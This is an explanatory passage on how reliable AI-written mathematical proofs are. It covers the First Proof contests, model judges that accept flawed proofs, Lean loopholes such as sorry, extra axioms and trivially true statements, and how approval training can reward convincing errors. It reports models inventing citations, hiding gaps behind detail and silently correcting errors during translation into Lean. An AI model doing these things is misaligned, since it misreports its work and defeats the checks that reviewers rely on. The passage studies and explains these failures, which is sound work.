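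The five proofs also don't show what the model could do alone. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems.

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google's system, Aletheia, appeared to solve six problems, though experts disagree about one. Together the two companies' systems may have solved eight. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not on the team, said the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

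Litt said that models often cite a real result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, where a reader can easily miss it. He added that the models "are not very honest", but the position of a mistake doesn't show an intention to hide it. Models and people catch mistakes more easily in short, simple steps, so the ones that survive will tend to be in long calculations.

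Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, said AI models make mistakes that "no human who would know what all these words mean" would make. This helps explain why experts find them hard to spot. When a person uses advanced terms correctly, a referee can usually assume they also have the basics right and read the routine parts quickly. That assumption isn't safe with a model. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organizers found some of the first-round solutions nearly impossible to check.

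### The second round

The team ran the next test itself, under rules set out in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Mathematicians contributed ten new problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They first tried the problems on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of them. Each competing system then had 24 hours for one attempt at all ten problems, without human help, and could use only publicly available models.

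Thirty anonymous referees met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade the 39 solutions. Two or three experts read each solution, which was labeled with a random animal name to hide which system had written it. The grades were "essentially flawless", minor revisions, major revisions, and reject, and the first two counted as a pass. An error called for minor rather than major revisions if an expert could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction.

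| System | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

The three academic entries are *harnesses*, programs that call models many times and have them check one another's answers. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, and timeouts spoiled part of Momus's run. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer passed.

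The other 22 solutions failed. At least five of these were explicitly presented as incomplete, so a reader would not have mistaken them for full proofs. Many of the rest had faults that someone reading quickly could miss.

Problem 4, from Larry Guth of MIT, was to prove an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT cited Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth for a theorem practically identical to the problem, from which the rest of the proof followed trivially. The paper exists but contains no such statement, and all three referees caught the error. ProofCouncil also failed to prove the inequality, in an attempt that cost $951, but it made some real progress and stated clearly that it hadn't proved the result.

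On problem 3, the UCLA system and ChatGPT both relied on a lemma that they attributed to published work, but the referees didn't find it in the cited sources. The referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA version and pointed out that a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's version is close to an open conjecture.

ChatGPT's error on problem 5 was subtler. The problem asked whether a certain random process can have more than one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT cited a theorem as holding everywhere, but the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", meaning it can fail on a set of measure zero. Handling those exceptions was the problem's main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a new method that impressed the referees.

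The referees often found that a solution explained routine steps in great detail but passed over the hardest one. The detail makes such a proof look careful, though little of it supports the hardest step. On problem 8, ChatGPT wrote clearly and at length about the easy material, but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works unrelated to the claim.

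The gaps may be largest where the models have the least published work to adapt. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams of the First Proof team suggests that the unsolved problems were further from anything in the literature. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a closely related published proof.

### Later results

The third round, in October 2026, penalized wrong answers. Referees scored each solution from −1 to 1, with 0 for an unanswered problem, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as correct. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now based on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Every submission from Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, contained major errors.

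The penalty didn't stop systems from submitting wrong proofs. Anthropic's entry, Siege, used Claude Opus 5.5 and declined to answer five of the problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Only three of its five submissions counted as correct. MerLean, another harness, based mainly on GPT-6 models, got four problems right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed.

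AI has also solved major open problems since the February round. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and posted a Lean version of the proof by early December.

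Most published AI proofs still depend on someone reading them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof, which leaves about 216 without one. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, about 4.6% of the total, but readers could hardly have checked all the rest by then. The paper also notes that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

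### A proof with one false step

Suppose C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from n, so that C(4, 2) = 6. Let

S(n) = 1/C(n, 0) + 1/C(n, 1) + … + 1/C(n, n).

**Claim.** As n grows, S(n) approaches 1.

1. The first term is 1/C(n, 0) = 1 for every n.
2. For any fixed k ≥ 1 and any n ≥ k, C(n, k) is at least (n/k)ᵏ. This grows without limit as n grows, so 1/C(n, k) approaches 0.
3. Taking the limit of each term, S(n) approaches 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1.

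The claim is false. The last term, 1/C(n, n), is also 1, so S(n) is never less than 2, and its limit is 2. Steps 1 and 2 are correct. The error is in Step 3, which assumes that the limit of the sum is the sum of the limits. Step 2 covers each fixed k, but the last term has k = n, which grows with n.

A reader could easily miss this because step 2 has the only inequality in the proof, so it seems to be the step that needs checking. Step 3 looks routine, and the same move works in a well-known calculation. The expression (1 + 1/n)ⁿ expands to a sum whose terms are C(n, k)/nᵏ. As n grows, each term approaches 1/k!, where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k, and adding these limits gives the correct answer, e ≈ 2.718.

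The quickest test is to calculate some values. S(4) is about 2.67, S(10) about 2.27, and S(100) about 2.02. Someone who stopped at S(10) might think the values were falling toward 1, so a large n helps. But a numerical test would not show that the calculation of e also skips a justification, because its answer is right.

A more general test is to ask what permits the exchange in step 3. Tannery's theorem gives one sufficient condition, which is that each kth term has a bound that does not depend on n and that these bounds have a finite sum. For (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, the bounds 1/k! work. For S(n), the kth term equals 1 when n = k, so every bound must be at least 1 and their sum is infinite.

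Solutions to research problems often can't be checked against a calculated number, but simple tests may still reveal errors. On problem 4, Momus's solution stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee exposed them by multiplying all the side lengths of both boxes by a number c. This multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so the inequalities can't hold at every size.

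### How well models grade proofs

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers have tested other models as judges. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues built ProofBench for this purpose (*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, 2025). It has 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 435 solutions by OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts with competition experience scored each solution from 0 to 7.

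Six models then graded the same solutions: o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Given only the problem and the solution, all six scored too high, by an average of 0.9 points for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o. The worst proofs were overscored the most, and on solutions that the experts had scored 0 to 2, o3 was 1.7 points too high on average. Giving o3 a correct solution and a marking scheme removed almost all of its average bias.

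Ma and colleagues' best judge, ProofGrader, takes the median of five such gradings by o3. To test it, they had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and had different judges choose one per problem. The experts' scores for ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for the choices of a simple judge that only labeled each proof correct or incorrect. Always choosing the proof with the highest expert score would have averaged 4.62.

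ProofGrader therefore chose almost as well as the experts. Part of its advantage over the simple judge is that it can rank the proofs, while the judge can't distinguish between two it labels correct. Even the experts' choices averaged well below 7, so for some problems none of the 16 proofs earned full marks. ProofGrader needs a correct solution for comparison, which nobody has for an open problem.

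ProofGrader sometimes gave solutions too much credit because they followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. As a grader, Gemini overrated its own solutions by an average of 1.42 points but scored o3's solutions about right.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer judges on harder mathematics. Each judge had to decide whether 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral exam problems were valid and explain why. Experts with PhD-level training had checked every proof in full. The third column below is the false acceptance rate. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the explanation also matches the experts' analysis.

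| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 50.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 44.8% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
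| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

Two smaller open models, gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, also accepted about 61% of the flawed proofs. At these rates, if half the proofs in a batch are flawed, about 25% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepts are wrong, compared with about 39% for Claude Opus 4.8. Those figures are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary batch, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a model judge had given inconsistent verdicts. All the judges predate GPT-6 Astra.

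A model that writes good proofs isn't necessarily good at judging others. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second on the undergraduate problems, but it accepted more flawed proofs than any other judge.

Running a judge several times can help. Kong and colleagues trained a judge on expert annotations and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks by the judge. On a held-out set, this method clearly outperformed GPT-5.5. Requiring unanimity can only reduce the number of flawed proofs that get through, but it can reject more valid ones.

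In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off with different instructions. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 on competition proofs. A strict prompt that asked for a step-by-step check made most of the models reject nearly every flawed proof, but also many correct ones.

Naik and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for accepting flawed proofs. Some judges repeated the false step and declared it valid. Others supplied an argument missing from the proof and didn't count the gap as an error. On the false claim about S(n), the first kind of judge would repeat that the limit applies to each term, and the second might assume that a suitable bound exists. One remedy was to ask the judge to repair the proof first, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

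Exam and competition problems have known solutions, so these results may not carry over to research. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) comes closer to research mathematics with a test for judges based on the referee reports from First Proof's second round. The test is small and leaves out solutions on which the referees disagreed, which may be the hardest to judge.

### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to detect?

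Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that they do, at least on problems with a definite final answer. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model solved problems and judged every model's solutions, including its own. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics and others on general knowledge and logical reasoning.

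As the model that wrote the solutions got stronger, the judges rejected a much smaller share of its wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of its right ones. Problem difficulty alone probably doesn't explain this result. Strong models may fail mostly on hard problems, where any error would be difficult to find, but Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and how often judges caught wrong answers to it.

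A judge therefore helps a weak model more than a strong one. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, the gap in accuracy between them shrank by about 76%, because the judge removed more of the smaller model's errors.

The study didn't test proofs. It counted a solution as correct if the final answer was right, even if the reasoning had a gap, and the models it tested are much weaker than current ones. There is some reason to expect the same pattern in proofs, because Kong and colleagues found that stronger models write more rigorous intermediate arguments, so any remaining error would be surrounded by sounder reasoning. The First Proof reports contain examples for and against this. Momus, the weakest system in the second round, made an error that a referee could expose by changing the size of a box, while ChatGPT's error on problem 5 took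 specialist knowledge to find. But all three referees noticed that ChatGPT had invented the theorem on problem 4.

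## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves open

A proof checker tests each step of a proof against fixed rules, so fluent writing can't hide a gap from it as it can from a referee or a model judge. Lean, the checker used for the recent AI results in mathematics, is a programming language in which people and models can write a theorem and its proof. Most of this work builds on Mathlib, a free library of definitions and proved theorems.

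Lean works like a typed programming language, whose compiler rejects code that puts text where a number belongs. In Lean, a mathematical statement is itself a type, and a proof is a *term* (an expression) of that type. For example:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

`Prop` is the type of statements, and `h` is a proof that `p` and `q` both hold. A proof of `q ∧ p` is a pair, with a proof of `q` first and a proof of `p` second. Since `h.right` has type `q` and `h.left` has type `p`, the pair has the correct type. In the opposite order, the first entry would have type `p` instead of `q`, and Lean would reject the proof.

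Few people write long proofs this way. Most use *tactics*, commands that build the term automatically. A tactic can be complicated and have bugs, but this does little harm because a small program called the *kernel* still checks whether the finished term has the type of the theorem.

An invented theorem fails immediately:

```lean
theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_exchange a b
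```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The name `Nat.add_exchange` fits Lean's style, but the real theorem is called `Nat.add_comm`, so Lean reports an unknown name. Lean also rejects a real theorem that doesn't prove what the step needs, because its type doesn't match. Looking up a legal citation doesn't check whether the case supports the claim it is cited for.

A skipped case also fails:

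```lean
theorem zero_or_positive : ∀ n : Nat, n = 0 ∨ 0 < n
  | k + 1 => Or.inr (Nat.succ_pos k)
```

The proof covers only numbers of the form k + 1, so Lean reports that the zero case is missing. Adding the line `| 0 => Or.inl rfl` completes the proof.

The false proof that S(n) approaches 1 would fail at step 3, where it exchanges a limit and a sum. Mathlib has a version of Tannery's theorem that permits the exchange, but using it requires a proof that suitable bounds exist, and none exist for S(n).

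Current models are very good at writing proofs that Lean accepts. When Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *FormalProofBench*, tested models on 200 advanced undergraduate and graduate problems, the best one proved 33.5%. By October 29, four systems had proved all 100 problems in the private test set of Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), at an average cost of between $0.56 and $9.35 per problem. The second benchmark grew out of the first, but its version has changed, so the scores aren't directly comparable. (It is unrelated to the ProofBench that tests judges of prose proofs.)

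Models still look for theorems that don't exist. Vals AI describes some of them repeatedly searching for one until they run out of turns, so they produce no proof rather than a false one.

### Unfinished proofs and extra axioms

In both benchmarks, experts wrote and reviewed the formal statements in advance, and the models only had to prove them. Even then, "Lean accepted it" can mean several things. Lean allows the word `sorry` in place of any proof, so that people can work on a long project in pieces. It gives a warning at that point, but later theorems can use the unproved one:

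```lean
theorem hard (n : Nat) : n + 1 = n := by sorry
theorem easy : 1 = 0 := hard 0
#print axioms easy
```

The proof of `easy` is correct if `hard` is true, so Lean's editor shows the usual blue check marks beside it. The last line lists everything that `easy` assumes, directly or through other theorems. Its output here is `sorryAx`, the marker for an unfinished proof.

An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one. With the line `axiom gift : 1 = 0`, a model could prove anything. A reviewer who runs `#print axioms` on the theorem would see `gift` listed. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a finished proof should depend on at most three built-in axioms: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If the proof depends on any other axiom, the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom.

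Ravi and colleagues rejected any submission that added an axiom. Vals AI runs `#print axioms` on every accepted proof but allows `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by running compiled code. A proof that uses it relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. Vals AI used to reject these proofs but reversed the decision because its instructions to the models had not ruled them out. The reversal changed seven models' results by one problem each.

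In a discussion on Lean's community chat, Kudryashov said that Mathlib's reviewers rely on Lean's warnings about `sorry` and would decline any contribution with a new axiom (Rute and Kudryashov, 2025). Kudryashov said this works well for honest mistakes, but not when somebody deliberately tries to fool the reviewers.

The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious and recommends checking them with a stricter tool, `comparator`. A trusted person first writes a file containing only the theorem statement. The tool builds the submitted proof in isolation, then checks that the proof's statement and definitions match the trusted file exactly and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, the tool also runs several independently written kernels, so a bug in one is not enough to let a false proof through.

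With these precautions, the false acceptance rate for a given formal statement should be very close to zero. The most likely remaining fault is in the trusted file. Lean can't check whether the statement there is the one its writer meant.

### True for the wrong reason

In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers. Subtracting two natural numbers has to give a natural number, so the result stops at zero. Division by zero also gives 0, which lets people write a fraction without first proving that its denominator is nonzero. These conventions don't cause contradictions, because the theorems that would otherwise fail have an extra condition. For example, the theorem that x · (1/x) = 1 requires x ≠ 0.

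But the conventions can change what a statement means. Suppose a bank wants to prove that a withdrawal never makes a balance negative, and a model writes:

```lean
theorem balance_ok (balance amount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - amount :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this, and `#print axioms` shows nothing suspicious. But the theorem is true only because natural numbers are never negative. It holds for someone who withdraws $300 from a balance of $200, since 200 − 300 is 0. A better version uses integers, which can be negative, and includes the missing condition:

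```lean
theorem balance_ok (balance amount : Int)
    (h : amount ≤ balance) : 0 ≤ balance - amount := by
  omega
```

Without the condition `h`, the integer version is false, so it can't be proved. The failed proof would have shown the bank the problem that the first version hid.

Division can have the same effect. The equation 1/x = 0 has no solution in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean x = 0 is a solution. An exercise that mistakenly asked for a proof that a solution exists would be a correct theorem in Lean.

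A convention can also make a true statement false when it is translated into Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook statement that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook implicitly assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the formal conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Three expert reviewers disagreed about how faithful this translation was, scoring it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

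Besides conventions, mistakes in a theorem's conditions or logical structure can make its formal version wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. One faulty Lean version omits the condition that the set is nonempty. That version is false because a function on an empty set has no maximum, so an attempt to prove it should fail. Another version reverses the order of "there is" and "for every". The theorem requires one point x where f(x) is at least f(y) for every y. With the order reversed, each y can have its own x, so choosing x = y makes the statement trivially true, even for functions that aren't continuous.

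People will probably notice a translation error that makes a theorem false when nobody can prove it. An error that makes the theorem trivial is more dangerous because it makes a proof easier to find.

### How often the translation is wrong

Zhang and colleagues had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A translation *compiles* if Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. It counted as faithful if it compiled and two other models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the last two systems in the table.

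| System | Translations that compile | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and a drafting model | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

The GPT-5.2 system with all the tools produced 198 translations that compiled. The judges rejected 67 of these, and three people reviewed all 67. A majority agreed that 54 were wrong, which is about 27% of the 198. A few of the translations the judges accepted were probably wrong too.

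With no other tools, compiler feedback raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203. The number the judges accepted as faithful rose from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled and failed their test also rose, from 9 to 76. When Lean reports an error, a model can remove it by changing the meaning of the statement, much as a coding assistant can stop a crash by replacing the missing data.

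Newer models seem much better. The judge rejected 54 compiling translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review found real errors in only four. The judge also graded the two models' translations differently in nine cases where Lean proved them equivalent, so it was at least inconsistent. However, Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and nobody checked the translations that the judge accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have trained on them. Research theorems often need new definitions, which give a translator more chances to make mistakes than a textbook exercise does.

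These tests used mostly correct statements. If people use Lean to find mistakes in a model's reasoning, the translation into Lean has to preserve those mistakes. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using 12,784 reasoning steps from correct solutions. They had a language model alter each step to make it false, then gave both versions to eight translation systems. A prover model tried to prove or refute each translation in Lean. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translation system had silently corrected the mistake.

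One step assumes that 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers made the step false by changing 45 to 51. When Kimina, a model trained specifically for translation into Lean, translated the altered step, it made x a natural number. But 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so no natural number satisfies the assumption. Anything follows from an assumption that can't be true, so the false step became a provable theorem. Kimina had correctly made x a real number when it translated the original step. Doing the same in the altered version would correct the translation and make the theorem false, as it should be.

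All four specialized translators often made such silent corrections. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, also corrected the most errors on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean proofs. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, silently corrected errors much less. The method can't detect a translation that is true but about something else, so the real rate of unfaithful translation is probably higher than the measured rate.

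*LeanSide* (2026) found the same pattern in students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had handled 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully, about ten times the rate for correct steps (18 of 1,038). In some cases the student's error kept the Lean statement from compiling, and the system corrected the error despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

### Two proofs about fluids

The difference between a proof and its statement also matters for the most famous results of 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, and the related Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated proof that it can, with a paper and a Lean version.

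The main theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that a smooth outside force can take a fluid at rest and drive its speed to infinity by time 1 while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The force acts only in a limited region and for a limited time, and the result holds for any positive viscosity. The theorem settles two of the four alternatives in the official problem statement, both of which allow an outside force.

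The main difficulty is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the outside force stays smooth. Any flow of an incompressible fluid, including one whose speed goes to infinity, satisfies the equations if the outside force is defined as whatever is left over in them. A Lean statement that omitted the smoothness condition would look almost the same and be far easier to prove.

The theorem doesn't show that a fluid can break down without an outside force. Without one, a fluid at rest stays at rest. A proof by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, made with heavy use of AI, covers the case with no outside force, so its flow has to be moving from the start. Tao (2026) describes its strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The strategy is to build an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one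 lies nearby. This proof also has a Lean version. Both proofs are correct, but a headline such as "AI solves Navier–Stokes" doesn't distinguish between them.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) raises a different objection to OpenAI's work, arguing that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper and so can't confirm that the paper's argument is right. Hansen also proves that no computer program can, in general, resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose.

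The objection matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper or reuse its methods. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that a formal proof certifies the written reasoning only if it follows that reasoning step by step. But a Lean proof that takes a different route can still establish the same theorem. The general impossibility result also has limited force here, because a mathematician can still compare one particular statement with its Lean version. OpenAI's paper is over 160 pages long, but its main theorem takes only a few lines. Checking those lines and the definitions behind them is much easier than checking the whole argument.

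Some proofs now have no written version to compare with the formal one. Tao reports that Alpöge used an internal AI model to produce an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that exists only in Lean. As of November 20, people were still working to verify it and extract its strategy.

### Proofs about software

Proof checkers can also verify programs. This has traditionally been slow work: verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

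The limits of such theorems matter as much as the proofs. Suppose a library comes with a proof that it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size if the program using it is single-threaded, meaning it does one thing at a time. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs. It also doesn't show that the library's answers are right, since a program can give a wrong answer without a memory error.

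Within those limits, a single proof can cover every possible input to a program, while testing shows only what happens on the inputs tried. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

The proof has to be about the program that runs. For example, a C function might compute the midpoint of two numbers as `(a + b) / 2`. It works on small numbers, so ordinary tests pass. It is also easy to prove in Lean that the midpoint of two natural numbers lies between them. Yet if a and b are both 2,000,000,000, their sum is too large for a 32-bit C integer, and C doesn't guarantee any particular result. The proof doesn't cover this case because Lean's natural numbers have no maximum. A proof that used 32-bit arithmetic would fail until someone fixed the code or added a limit on a and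 b.

A single test with two large numbers would also expose the bug. Tests run the real program with its real compiler and hardware, so they can reveal false assumptions in a proof. This is a good reason to keep testing verified software, especially near the limits stated in the theorem.

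## Does training on human approval make errors more convincing?

A proof checker or a set of tests can supply a training reward only for tasks that someone can state precisely. Developers use human preferences to train models on explanations, advice and most everyday questions. A rater who doesn't notice an error can't mark the answer down for it. If the wrong answer also looks better than the correct one, training will reward the wrong answer.

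### From a missed error to a reward

Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with a wrong one that sounds more convincing. The rater notices the error with probability d and then always chooses the correct answer. If the rater misses the error, the wrong answer wins with probability q. So

chance that the wrong answer wins = (1 − d)q

Suppose a rater who misses the error prefers the wrong answer with probability q = 0.7, and a rater who catches it always picks the correct answer. The wrong answer then wins most comparisons only if d, the rater's chance of catching the error, is below 1 − 0.5/0.7, or about 0.29. It wins 63% of the time if the rater catches one such error in ten, and 35% if the rater catches half. If q is 0.5 or less, the wrong answer never wins a majority, even if the rater misses every error.

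A reward model turns these win rates into scores. Under the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model,

score of A − score of B = ln[p/(1 − p)]

where p is the probability that raters prefer A to B. A win rate of 63% puts the wrong answer 0.53 above the correct one, and a win rate of 35% puts it 0.62 below.

Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze an idealized version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β means stronger optimization.

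Suppose a model gives the convincing wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct one 80% of the time, and β is 5. Training raises the wrong answer's share to about 78% if the raters catch one error in ten, but lowers it to about 1% if they catch half.

A wrong answer can win most comparisons with correct answers and still score lower than they do on average. Suppose there are ten possible correct answers, and the wrong answer beats nine of them 60% of the time but loses 99% of the time to the tenth, which makes the error obvious. The wrong answer wins 54% of comparisons on average, yet it scores about 0.09 below the average correct answer, because the formula gives the near-certain loss enough weight to outweigh the nine narrower wins.

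Training can also make a model more accurate while making its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose 20% of a model's answers have obvious errors, which raters catch 90% of the time, and 20% have subtle errors, which they catch half the time. With q at 0.7 and β at 1, the formulas give these results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 83% |
| Answers with obvious errors | 20% | 2% |
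| Answers with subtle errors | 20% | 15% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters miss | 30% | 45% |
| Missed errors as a share of all answers | 12% | 8% |

The false acceptance rate rises by half, but a reader still misses fewer errors than before. A rise in false acceptance is therefore clearly bad only if accuracy doesn't improve enough to offset it.

### What raters choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that human comparisons can favor wrong answers. *Sycophancy* here means telling users what they want to hear, such as agreeing with a mistaken belief. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons collected by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.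 But no single feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. The model scored an answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It did this much less often when the correction explained the mistake, but still 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard.

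The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts by a model that the researchers had told to be sycophantic. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's training, but best-of-N selection with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds measured.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker preference for agreement in HH-RLHF and two other datasets. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer validated what the user said. The grader matched the majority of three human labelers on 92% of a test set.

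| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Agreement is often appropriate, and much of the preference for it came from cases where the user was right. On valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer led by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them.

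That seems right, but an average can hide prompts on which the reward favors the wrong reply. Shapira and colleagues looked for such prompts using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

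When the reward model favored agreement with the user on a question, best-of-N selection made agreement more common as N grew, and on the other questions it made agreement less common. This is good evidence that optimization can strengthen a bias in the reward. It is only indirect evidence about errors in code, references and proofs, because an invented package or a false lemma usually doesn't confirm anyone's opinion.

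Two human studies from 2026 give more direct evidence on how closely people examine what they read. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models tried to persuade people about the answers to scientific reasoning questions. In the planned tests, models arguing for the truth had no advantage over those arguing for a falsehood. Participants relied less on an adviser with a bad record when they had outside feedback about its answers. Because the researchers had told the models to mislead, the experiment measures how easily a model can fool people but doesn't test whether approval training teaches it to do so.

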